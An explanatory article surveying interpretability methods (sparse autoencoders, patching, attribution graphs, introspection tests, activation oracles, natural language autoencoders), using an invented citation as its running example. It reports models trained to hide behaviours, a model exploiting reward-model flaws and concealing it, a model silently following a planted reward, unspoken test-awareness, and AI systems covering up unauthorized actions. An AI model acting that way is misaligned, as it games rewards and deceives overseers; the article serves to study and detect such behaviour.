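The first line computes a number for every feature, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. The second multiplies each remaining feature's direction by its number and adds the results to give x̂, an approximation of x. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x̂. Some versions add a penalty for feature activity, λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …), to the training loss instead of fixing k.

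When the model begins an invented title, x̂ might be 3.1 times one direction plus 1.4 times another plus a few more. The directions have no names, so another language model usually reads the passages on which a feature is most active and proposes a description, such as "academic journal titles". Researchers then score the description by how well it predicts where the feature is active. Passages on which the feature is strongly active could inflate these scores, so *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) recomputed them on randomly chosen passages.

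The method can find concepts that nobody was looking for, which would be useful if a model had an unexpected reason for inventing a source. It leaves out whatever x̂ fails to reproduce, and a feature's name is only an interpretation of when it is active. The evidence is only correlational until someone changes the feature. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also points out that nobody has a list of a network's true features, so it is hard to tell whether an autoencoder has recovered them.

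### Causal interventions

Causal interventions test whether an internal state affects the output. In ablation, researchers remove a component by setting it to zero or its average value. In steering, they add a multiple of a direction v to the activations, so that x becomes x + αv. Goel and colleagues steered Claude 3.5 Haiku by turning down its refusal feature. In patching, researchers copy a component's value from one run of the network into another.

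Patching allows a particularly specific comparison. For example, researchers could run the model on a request for a paper by a real author, and then on the same request with a made-up author. They would then repeat the first run with one component overwritten by its value from the second. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, define the importance of a component e as

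S(e, x, x′) = Y(x, M_e(x′)) − Y(x, M_e(x))

where x is the original prompt, x′ is the altered one, M_e(x) is the value that the component takes on prompt x, and Y measures the output. (They average each term, in case the output is random.) If the probability of "I don't know of one" rises from 0.05 to 0.65 after the patch, S is 0.60, and the component evidently carries information about whether the author is familiar.

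Researchers often look for a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that produces some behaviour. They compute S for every connection, average it over many prompts and keep the connections that matter most. Calculating S exactly takes two runs per connection per prompt, which is too slow for large networks. Most researchers therefore estimate S by multiplying the change in an activation by the gradient, the rate at which the output responds to small changes in that activation.

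Unlike a probe, an intervention gives evidence of a cause, but it shows only that a particular change, made on particular prompts, altered the output. A different altered prompt can give a different score. Pushing the activations strongly along some direction may also put the network into a state that no real prompt would produce, and its behaviour there may have little to do with how it normally works.

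### Attribution graphs

Interventions test one suspected cause at a time, whereas an attribution graph is meant to trace the whole step-by-step computation from a single prompt to the model's response. Anthropic presented the approach in March 2025 in its *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where it publishes its interpretability research.

Researchers first train a replacement for the network's feed-forward steps. The replacement resembles a sparse autoencoder, except that it learns to predict what a feed-forward step will output from what goes in. They run the original network on one prompt and hold the attention weights fixed at the values from that run. They also add an error term for whatever the replacement fails to reproduce, so that the final output stays the same. With attention fixed, each feature's input is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms.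 The contribution of feature s to feature t is

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

where a_s is how active feature s is and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection on this prompt. If a feature for unfamiliar names has an activity of 3 and a connection of 0.5 to a feature for unknown papers, it contributes 1.5. The researchers remove the weak links, group similar features and draw what remains as a graph.

For an invented citation, such a graph might show that features for "asked for a source" and "academic title" drove the first word of the title, while a feature for unknown papers was active but had little influence. That would look like a habit of supplying citations overriding a signal that the paper was unknown.

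The links show causal effects inside the replacement model, but they are only hypotheses about the original network, which researchers can test by steering the same features there. The graph also leaves out anything in the error terms or the removed links, and it does not explain why attention went where it did. That last gap would have hidden the cause that Goel and colleagues found, which involved a shift in attention.

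### Information that untrained networks also contain

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis at the time found places in its brain whose activity predicted the emotions in the pictures, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper from the same group as Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, recommends that interpretability researchers likewise run their whole analysis on a network that cannot contain the mechanism they are looking for, such as one with random weights, and see whether they still find it.

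Methods that read activations often give similar results on a network with random weights. In one experiment, researchers trained probes to tell positive from negative film reviews using the activations of BERT, an older language model from Google. They trained the same kind of probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Probes on every layer of the real BERT did much better than guessing, but at no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those on the random copies, although the later layers showed an upward trend. Probes can do this well on a random network because it scrambles the words of a review without erasing them, so a probe can still learn that the activations produced by "awful" go with negative reviews.

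The comparison gives a simple significance test. If B is the number of random networks, then

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the real one) / (B + 1)

If 30 of 100 random networks match the real one, p is 31/101, or about 0.31, so the result could easily come from the architecture and the data alone. If none matches, p is about 0.01, and even 20 random networks would be enough to bring p below the usual threshold of 0.05.

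Some findings hold only partly under this test. The group used Pythia-160M, a small open model, to repeat an experiment in which probes predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations for their names. The token vectors explained about 45% of the variation before any layer had run. With random layers, this fell to about 38% by the end of the network. It stayed somewhat higher with the trained layers, and by the final layers the difference was about 25 standard deviations. So training had added information about geography, but much of the probe's success came from the token vectors.

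A probe for unknown papers needs the same control. It may score well only because requests for nonexistent papers contain odd combinations of words. A probe on a random network would then score well too. The activations would still contain the information, but the probe's score would not show that the trained network had worked out that it did not know the paper.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of check on sparse autoencoders. They compared trained Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters (weights) with several random versions of each. Some versions had entirely random weights, while another kept the trained token vectors and randomised everything else. As a control, they also fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, so that no token had a consistent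 vector.

For each version, the researchers trained autoencoders on 100 million tokens of text, with 32 active features per token, and sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B wrote a description of each feature. It was then given passages with certain words marked and judged, from the description alone, whether the marked words activated the feature. In many settings, the descriptions for random networks scored about as well as those for trained ones. Only the descriptions for the noise control scored around chance.

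A likely reason is that many features in the random networks responded to a single word or part of a word. One was active on "small", and another on "Stark", whether in Starkville, Tony Stark or a company called Stark Raving Solutions. Such features are easy to describe, and a network can have them without understanding the text. The average score did not reflect that features in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of words, such as phrases about economic development, while those in the random models stayed tied to particular words.

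Heap and colleagues argue that a good average score is not enough to show that an autoencoder has found something the network learned. They do not conclude that autoencoders fail on trained networks. They mention an earlier study in which such scores did separate trained from random single-layer networks, and another in which autoencoders extracted much more structure about chess from trained networks than from random ones. In their own tests, the random versions of the smallest models scored relatively poorly, but the gap between random and trained versions narrowed in larger models. They also allow that an autoencoder may be describing a random network correctly, since even random layers carry forward the structure of their input.

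### Whether the network uses the information

Interventions are the usual way to establish whether a model uses the information read from its activations, but their results can be unstable. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard calculated exact importance scores for every connection in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. The model had to finish sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". The scores varied a lot from one sentence to the next, even though all the sentences came from the same generator.

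They then tested how much this affects the circuits that researchers report. They repeated the search for circuits on 100 resampled versions of the data, using three standard tasks and three models with up to about a billion parameters. They also reworded prompts, changed how they corrupted the inputs and varied the method's settings. They compared two circuits by dividing the number of connections found in both by the number found in at least one. Two circuits of 100 connections each that share 50 would score 50/150, or about 0.33.

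Small changes in the data or the settings produced very different circuits, and the fast estimates added noise to scores that already varied. The paper recommends that researchers routinely resample their data and report how much their circuits change, which few do. A published circuit for invented citations might therefore have looked quite different if the researchers had used another hundred requests.

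Redundancy can also hide a component's role. When researchers remove a component that the network uses, others may compensate and keep the output the same. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites earlier research on this "hydra effect". It also cites evidence of the opposite error, in which a patch activates a route the network was not using and makes an idle component look important.

A sensible description also doesn't guarantee that a feature affects the model's behavior. *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* (Goel, Kauvar and Turner, 2026) reports that a feature's links to later parts of the network help predict whether steering it will have an effect. For example, a feature described as "this paper does not exist" could be active exactly when that description applies and still have few links to anything that affects the citation.

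### When two circuits fit the same outputs

Suppose a very small network screens references. Its first input, a, is 1 if the author is familiar and 0 otherwise. Its second input, b, is the same for the title. The network should flag a reference if exactly one of the two is familiar, since that suggests a mix-up. It has four internal units:

h₁ = max(0, a − b)

h₂ = max(0, b − a)

h₃ = a + b

h₄ = max(0, a + b − 1)

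It flags the reference if h₁ + h₂ + h₃ − 2h₄ is more than 0.5.

| Author familiar (a) | Title familiar (b) | h₁ + h₂ | h₃ − 2h₄ | Total | Flag? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

One investigator deletes h₃ and h₄ and finds that the network still gives the right answer every time. She concludes that the network detects two mismatches, a familiar author with an unfamiliar title or the reverse. Her colleague deletes h₁ and h₂ instead and also gets the right answer every time. He concludes that the network counts familiar items and flags cases where exactly one is familiar. The two remaining circuits produce the same outputs but describe different algorithms.

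The difference matters when the inputs change. Suppose the author and the title are both vaguely familiar, with a = b = 0.6. The mismatch circuit gives 0, which predicts no flag, while the counting circuit gives 1.2 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.8, which predicts a flag. The full network also gives 0.8 and flags the reference, so the first investigator would be wrong.

Changing one unit at a time shows that both explanations are incomplete. When the author and title are both familiar, the total is 0 and the network does not flag the reference. Copying in the value of h₁ from a case where only the author is familiar raises the total to 1, which produces a flag. Deleting h₄ alone also produces a flag. Both pairs of units therefore affect the answer. Neither investigator could have seen this by deleting a whole pair and checking only whether the flag changed.

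Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, searched systematically for such rival explanations. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each on the same yes-or-no rule, known as XOR. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit, and they found 85 that reproduced its answers perfectly on their own. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistent with its activations. Each circuit had about 536 valid interpretations on average, for a total of more than 45,000.

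They also worked in the other direction, choosing an algorithm and then looking for it in the network. Their test was a strict form of patching. They changed an intermediate step of the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network and checked whether both gave the same output. They tried two rival algorithms, and both passed perfectly. Together they fitted the network in 159 different places.

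Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of ways to fit an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

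These networks are tiny compared with a language model, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the problem may not carry over. But they think anyone who believes it disappears at scale should show why. When they trained a network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. A language model does a vast number of things with the same weights, so there may be fewer rival explanations of each one.

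Some researchers would reply that an explanation need not be unique if it predicts what the network does and helps people control it. That is reasonable if the aim is to stop a model from inventing citations, because any explanation that leads to a working intervention is enough. It is less satisfactory if the aim is to find out why the model invented them. Two explanations could pass the same ablation tests even though one describes a deliberate deviation ("the model represented the paper as unknown and supplied a title to impress the user") and the other a bias ("a habit of completing references overrode a weak signal that the paper was unknown").

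Another reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity did not single out one explanation in their networks, and they ask whether one extra neuron is a good reason to dismiss an explanation that also differs in other ways. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends a wider range of interventions, chosen so that the rival explanations predict different results. For an invented citation, one such intervention might be to alter what the model represents about the listener, as in the earlier test.

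### Google DeepMind's practical tests of sparse autoencoders

Researchers can also judge a method by whether it helps with a task whose answers they already know. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders, and had listed scaling them to larger models as one of its two main goals in an earlier progress update. *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025) then tested whether the autoencoders helped detect harmful intent in users' prompts.

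Detectors built on autoencoder features did worse than plain linear probes on prompts that differed from the training examples, the case that interested the team. One might have expected autoencoders to help here, because a plain probe can rely on incidental details of its training set. A detector should depend less on such details if the autoencoder's features match the network's real concepts. The team gave further research on autoencoders a lower priority.

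*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, which reports on a separate comparison, argues that this kind of test had been too rare. Most studies had judged autoencoders by measures such as how accurately they rebuild activations, which are weak evidence of usefulness. But it also calls further work on more ambitious versions reasonable, since a future version might help even if the current one does not.

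The test also favoured probes in one respect, because the researchers had labelled examples of harmful prompts. Autoencoders are most attractive when nobody knows what to look for. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in a note for Anthropic on *Turn-Averaged Sparse Autoencoders*, still describe them as "a valuable tool". Trustworthy labels for deliberate deviation are scarce, which makes an unsupervised method appealing but also makes it hard to check whether the features it finds are the right ones.

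### From complete reverse-engineering to narrower problems

By 2025, some leading researchers no longer expected to understand a large network completely. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, said in a podcast that this idea "hasn't really panned out", as quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*. He did not think interpretability could give the robust guarantees some people wanted. According to the summary of Rob Wiblin's interview with Nanda (2025), picking up 90% of the concepts a model is using, 90% of the time, could still be a great help alongside other safety methods.

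In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. The team would instead choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure progress on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for those problems. Researchers could still follow their curiosity, but should limit the time they spend doing so and then test what they had learned on a proxy task.

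The team also recommends "method minimalism", which means starting with simple methods, such as prompting the model, reading its chain of thought, steering or probing, and developing something more complex only if those fail. It recommended this partly because it judged that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models, complex environments and long chains of thought (quoted in Henry, 2026, *Unread, Not Unreadable*).

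One reader criticised the change in a comment on the announcement, arguing that the most important scientific breakthroughs are almost impossible to justify in advance by their uses, and asking how Newton or Darwin could have done so. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that interpretability requires more resources than methods that only look at outputs, but now has to beat them on the same measures. On this view, research will survive if it scores well, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. This is a fair worry for lie detection in particular, because a probe can score well without detecting lies.

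Anthropic announced a similar change a year later. According to Lindsey, its interpretability team had mainly worked on a long-term plan to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the previous year, it had shifted towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now focuses on detecting misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, along with basic research on how models think and generalise.

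Recent incidents were one reason for the change. Lindsey writes that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorized actions. The team now helps investigate such cases, and the conclusions often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or on what in its situation led to the decision.

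## Methods that put internal states into words

The quickest way to investigate a model's reasoning is to ask the model about it. A user can ask an assistant that cited a nonexistent paper whether it knew the paper did not exist, and some lie detectors rely on follow-up questions such as "did you lie?". But a model can write a fluent account of its reasoning without any access to that reasoning.

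Anthropic's 2025 research with attribution graphs found that Claude 3.5 Haiku explained a sum differently from how it had calculated it. To add 36 and 59, the model used one route to estimate the rough size of the sum and another to work out that it must end in 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens. It had presumably learned to explain sums from text in which people explain them, and had learned a different way of doing them. Nothing suggests that it meant to mislead anyone, but nothing in the wording of its explanation showed that it was wrong.

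### When a self-report counts as verified

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets out four criteria for saying that a model is aware of one of its internal states. One is that the model's description of the state must be accurate, which the account of addition was not. Another is that the description must be grounded, meaning that it depends causally on the state and would change if the state changed. A model that calls itself a transformer is accurate, but its description may not be grounded, because it may only be repeating something from its training.

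The third criterion is that the influence must be internal and not pass through the model's own text. A model fails this criterion if it infers from its earlier replies that someone has jailbroken it, because any other reader could infer the same. The last criterion is a metacognitive representation, which means the network must register that it is in the state before or while reporting it. Suppose researchers stimulate a model's representation of love and ask what it is thinking about. It may write "I am thinking about" because answers to that question usually start that way, and then "love" because the stimulation has made that the most likely next word. In that case, the model would not have registered its own state until it finished the sentence.

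The statement "I knew that the paper did not exist" would count as a report of the model's internal state only if it were true, if it changed when researchers altered the model's representation of the paper as unknown, and if the model had not inferred it from rereading the citation. The last condition is hard to guarantee in an ordinary conversation because the citation is still in the text. A model may well recognise a reference as fake on a second look without having done so while writing it.

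### Planting a thought and asking about it

To test whether a report is grounded, researchers need to know the model's internal state, and one way to know it is to create it. Lindsey did this with several Claude models. For each of 50 words, Lindsey recorded a model's activations on the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the word, then subtracted the average activations for other words to get a vector representing the concept. Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into its network, asked whether it detected one and what it was about, and on some trials added the vector to the residual stream. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported a thought before the word appeared in its answer, named the thought correctly and wrote coherently throughout.

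Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. The production models reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection, though with that many trials the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 3%. The same vectors did not make the model more likely to say yes to unrelated questions whose answer was no, so a general bias toward yes does not explain its successes.

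In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. In another, with "amphitheaters", it began to deny an injection, wrote the word by accident and only then reported it, so the report fails the criterion of internality. Lindsey warns that colourful details in successful answers, such as a thought feeling "overly intense", may be invented.

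Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to the question of intent. Lindsey wrote an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Opus 4.1's side of a conversation and then asked the model about it. The model called the word an accident. But if Lindsey also injected the concept of bread at an earlier point, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier activations as well as on the text. The experiment also led the model to claim an intention it never had. A model's statement that it did or did not mean to invent a citation may likewise carry some information about its earlier state and still be wrong.

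### Detecting that something is odd

Researchers outside Anthropic cannot inject anything into Opus 4.1, so they have repeated the experiment on open models. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) used 821 concepts and two of the largest open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of its usable answers and Llama in 31.7%. Neither reported one in a few dozen trials without an injection.

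The models were much worse at identifying the injected concept. Correct identifications peaked at 13.9% for Qwen and 12.9% for Llama. About three quarters of Qwen's wrong answers were "apple", whatever concept the researchers had injected. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is, and then guess. Some guesses are correct because the injection makes the model more likely to write the word for that concept.

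Their controls also show how fragile the reports are. At one setting that worked well for the real question, Qwen said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than the rate for the real question. But at many other layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself.

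Even a model that reports only that "something is unusual" may not be monitoring its activations. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added a third kind of trial, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept, without any change to its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B had both passed a version of Lindsey's test, but they often reported an injected thought in these trials too. When the researchers added a response option for manipulation through the prompt, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. The models may have been reacting to any irregularity, including an odd prompt.

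Singh and colleagues accept that some of these models might be able to introspect, but argue that the test cannot show it. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever their overall size passed some threshold would be accurate and causally grounded, yet nobody would say it was examining its own thoughts. They also reanalysed experiments in which models learned to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' own activations. Small classifiers that saw only the input words did as well as the models or better. A similar control would suit most self-reports. If someone who has only the conversation can produce the same report, the report is not evidence that the model has access to its internal states.

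*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studies the underlying mechanism, mainly in Google's Gemma 3 27B, and finds a two-stage circuit. Soon after the point of injection, some features respond to disturbances in many different directions. These features suppress later ones that otherwise produce the default answer, "no". Naming the concept depends on largely separate mechanisms in later layers, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's behavioural findings. The circuit is more elaborate than a bias towards saying yes, but it still seems to be a general detector of disturbances.

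The same study found that assistants detect more than they report. When the researchers removed the direction in Gemma's activations that produces refusals, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. A likely reason is that training teaches assistants to deny having thoughts. *Latent Introspection* describes a model that denied an injection in its answers while its residual stream carried clear signals of one. Giving the model accurate information about how introspection works in AI raised its detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%, with only 0.6 percentage points more false alarms. An assistant's denial is therefore weak evidence that no injection occurred.

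It is unclear how much of this applies to invented citations. In all these experiments, researchers disturbed the network or the prompt, and the model had to detect the disturbance. A model that invents a reference during ordinary work is running as usual, so a mechanism that detects disturbances might have nothing to detect.

### Training a model to describe its habits

What models report depends heavily on wording and small internal changes, so one option is to train them to report more. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) did this with a 7-billion-parameter model, which learned to name injected concepts it had not seen in training. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to report their habits instead of their momentary states.

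They fine-tuned hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known behaviour, such as playing down fire risks or mentioning tidal pools in any context. Then they trained an introspection adapter, a single small set of extra weights that fits onto any of the copies. Its training minimised

loss(A) = − average of log p(yᵢ | x; M + Δᵢ + A)

where M stands for the original model's weights, Δᵢ for the changes that gave copy i its behaviour, and A for the adapter. The question x asks about unusual habits, and yᵢ is the true description of copy i's behaviour. Only A changes during this training, and it is the same for every copy. No fixed answer would suit them all, so the adapter has to draw on whatever Δᵢ put into the network. A second round of training favoured accurate descriptions over invented ones.

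Shenoy and colleagues tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviours and were further trained not to disclose them. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With the adapter, at least one guess was right 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best tool that reads activations. Much simpler adapters, including a single vector added at one layer, also worked to some extent. The researchers infer that the models already contained the information and needed little help to report it.

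However, the adapter has a high false-positive rate. When a model has none of the behaviours the adapter was trained to describe, the adapter often reports one anyway. It also seems better at revealing what a model does than why. One test model had learned to exploit dozens of flaws in the automatic grader used in training, and to hide this. The model reported 16 of its 52 behaviours with the adapter, against 2 without it, but never mentioned the aim behind them.

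An adapter might get an assistant to say "I give references even when I have none", which would point to a bias that researchers could then confirm from its behaviour. This statement would not explain why one answer contained a fake reference. The method also works less well on behaviour that the original model had before researchers copied it, which would often include a habit of inventing references. In a small test, models reported such behaviours 8% to 10% of the time, compared with 22% to 26% when they had acquired the same behaviours later.

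### Asking a second model

Another approach leaves the model under study alone and trains a second one to read its activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned copies of four language models to answer questions about the original model's activations. The prompt to an oracle contains placeholder tokens followed by a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?". At each placeholder, the researchers add an activation vector v from the model under study to the oracle's own vector h, after scaling it to the same length:

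h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The oracles learned from about a million examples of three kinds. In some, the oracle had to answer questions about the instructions a model had received, and in others, yes-or-no questions about a text. In the largest group, it had to predict the words just before or after the point where the activations came from.

The hardest tests involved models with secrets that did not appear in the text. In one, a model gave hints about a secret word that it had been trained never to say. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method for reading activations. In another, the oracle recovered hidden instructions 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method. The oracles had not been trained on activations from models with this kind of extra training, so the results suggest that they had learned something fairly general.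 But Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the oracles often guess wrongly and tend to answer even when their confidence is low, because nobody trained them to express doubt.

In March 2026, *Current activation oracles are hard to use* reported disappointing results from applying the released oracles to more realistic problems. Nearly half of the answers in one set were too vague to be useful, such as "The model is uncertain about its calculations", which fits almost any mathematics problem. More specific answers were often wrong. For example, while the model worked on a puzzle about melting ice cubes, the oracle said the model was thinking about the eggs laid by two hens.

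Correct answers were also hard to interpret. Much of the training consists of recovering nearby words, so an oracle can often answer by reconstructing the text around the activation and paraphrasing it, a shortcut known as text inversion. The oracle is also a capable language model, so it can answer some questions without activations. On topics that Chinese models censor, it answered as well or better when the researchers gave it none.

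The critique therefore includes tests in which neither shortcut should help. In one, a model worked on problems that lacked a necessary fact, such as the dimensions of a swimming pool. At certain points, the researchers replaced its words with those it had written when given the full problem, so that the oracle received activations for identical words in both situations. In 53 of 54 cases, the oracle gave the same verdict for both versions on whether information was missing. The activations at those few words may not have contained any sign of the missing fact, in which case no method could have found it there. Another test compared answers that a user's stated preference had swayed with answers that it had not. The oracle's AUROC was 0.60 at best, while a probe on the same activations reached 0.77. The probe's figure is probably too high because the researchers scored it on its own training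 data.

The oracle had some successes, such as picking the right reason for a change of course from four options 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a language model that saw only the text, but this test had just 15 questions. The critics acknowledge that they may have used the oracles for the wrong tasks, and they remain hopeful about the general idea. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) has since changed the training to use text written by the model under study and questions whose answers can't be guessed from nearby words. The oracles' answers became less vague and included fewer invented details, but the improvement was modest.

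Asking an oracle whether a model knew that a citation was fake suggests an answer, and the oracle may be able to use its own knowledge to judge whether the title is real. A sensible precaution would be to repeat the question twice, once with activations from a request for a real paper and once with no activations. If the answer stays the same, it did not come from the activations.

### Describing an activation well enough to rebuild it

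Adapters and oracles both need training examples for which researchers know the right answer. Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, do without them for most of their training. The method uses two models, both of which start as copies of the one under study:

1. The original model reads a text, and the researchers record one activation vector, h.
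2. The activation verbaliser receives h in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of it, z, which runs to a few paragraphs.
3. The reconstructor receives only z and tries to rebuild the vector. Its attempt is ĥ.
4. Training compares ĥ with h. It adjusts the reconstructor to bring the two closer together, and it rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that made a close match possible.

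Both models are thus working to reduce the same reconstruction error:

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. The autoencoders in the study reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

Two untrained copies cannot do this at first, because the verbaliser's initial descriptions are nonsense. The researchers therefore begin with supervised training on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they asked to guess what a model reading each text would be "thinking" about. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. The verbaliser describes activations as thoughts at least partly because it was trained on these guesses.

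#### Why a good reconstruction can come from a false description

The reconstruction error measures how closely the vector rebuilt from the description matches the whole original, and the part that interests an investigator may be very small. Suppose an activation has three components, with 6 for the topic, 3 for the style and 0.5 for "this paper is unknown", and that the average activation is zero. A description that gets the topic and style right but says the paper is known might lead to a reconstruction of (6, 3, −0.5). The squared error is 1, and the squared length of the original is 36 + 9 + 0.25 = 45.25, so the score is 1 − 1/45.25, or about 0.98. The description is wrong about the only component that matters for the invented citation, but this lowers the score so little that training does little to correct it.

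The two models could also develop a private code, where the descriptions carry information that the reconstructor can use but a human reader would miss. In some early runs without the supervised start, the descriptions drifted into garbled text while the reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in the final versions by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering them and translating them into French. The reconstruction score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to lie in the plain meaning.

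Invented details are the bigger problem in practice. The researchers used another model to check the descriptions' claims about the input text. For a text about the historical records of Korea's Joseon dynasty, the verbaliser's description included a particular source that was not in the text. Such a claim is false but close to the subject, so it may still help the reconstructor get roughly the right result. The descriptions were right about broad themes more often than specifics. Overall, a substantial share of the claims were false, and that share stayed roughly flat during training even as reconstruction improved.

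A claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim also tends to damage the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, although the effect is too noisy to settle individual cases. All this evidence concerns claims about the text, which can be checked against the text itself. There is no such record of the model's thinking, so the error rate for claims about that is unknown. The verbaliser might also present its own inferences as the model's thoughts. For example, if an activation encodes only an unfamiliar title, the verbaliser could infer that the model is making up a reference.

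#### How the researchers tested the descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran five evaluations in which they knew what the activations should contain. For three Claude models, the descriptions became more informative as reconstruction improved, though some gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% on a classification task for the Claude Opus 4.6 version. A model that could read the original text would probably do well on all five tasks, so these scores show progress in training more than practical value.

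A stricter test is to edit a description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description of its activations at the end of that line suggested that it was already planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activations. When they added it at sufficient strength, the model stopped ending the poem with "rabbit". It often switched to "mouse" or "house", but the intervention worked only about half the time, and some endings were odd.

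The second editing experiment is directly relevant to deliberate deviation. A user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers. The model nearly always replied with an even number and never mentioned the reward, although descriptions of its activations mentioned both the request and the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of a single token and steered the model with the difference, it gave odd numbers more often than after a random change of the same kind.

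The model seems to have represented a reason to depart from the request, and changing that representation changed the answer. None of the self-reports could establish this much. The behaviour might still have been a trained reflex to follow whatever is labelled as a reward, because the same edit would affect such a reflex too. The behaviour also depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

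The researchers used indirect checks for beliefs that nobody can observe. In pre-release audits of Claude, the descriptions sometimes suggested that a model suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested. To check this, the researchers made test prompts more realistic and, in separate runs, steered the model towards or away from the idea of being tested. The share of transcripts with signs of suspicion generally moved in the expected direction. This supports comparing the share between conditions, but the share is not the probability that the model held the belief, and the researchers warn against reading it that way.

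#### The auditing benchmark

The practical test was an automated audit of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the automatic graders used in training, and to conceal this. For instance, it put chocolate in recipes because it had learned from fabricated documents that reward models favour this. An AI agent had to find the motive behind dozens of such oddities. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents without access to the model's training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time when they could use the method, and less than 3% of the time when they could not, even with other interpretability tools.

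That is an improvement on a hard task, although most of the audits still failed. The method helped agents connect the oddities to a common cause, but it did not significantly increase the number they found. Its results also depended on the choice of layer. The output of an autoencoder trained on activations from two-thirds of the way through the network never mentioned reward models, while the output of one trained on activations from just before the middle did. An investigator with a new model would not know in advance which layer to use.

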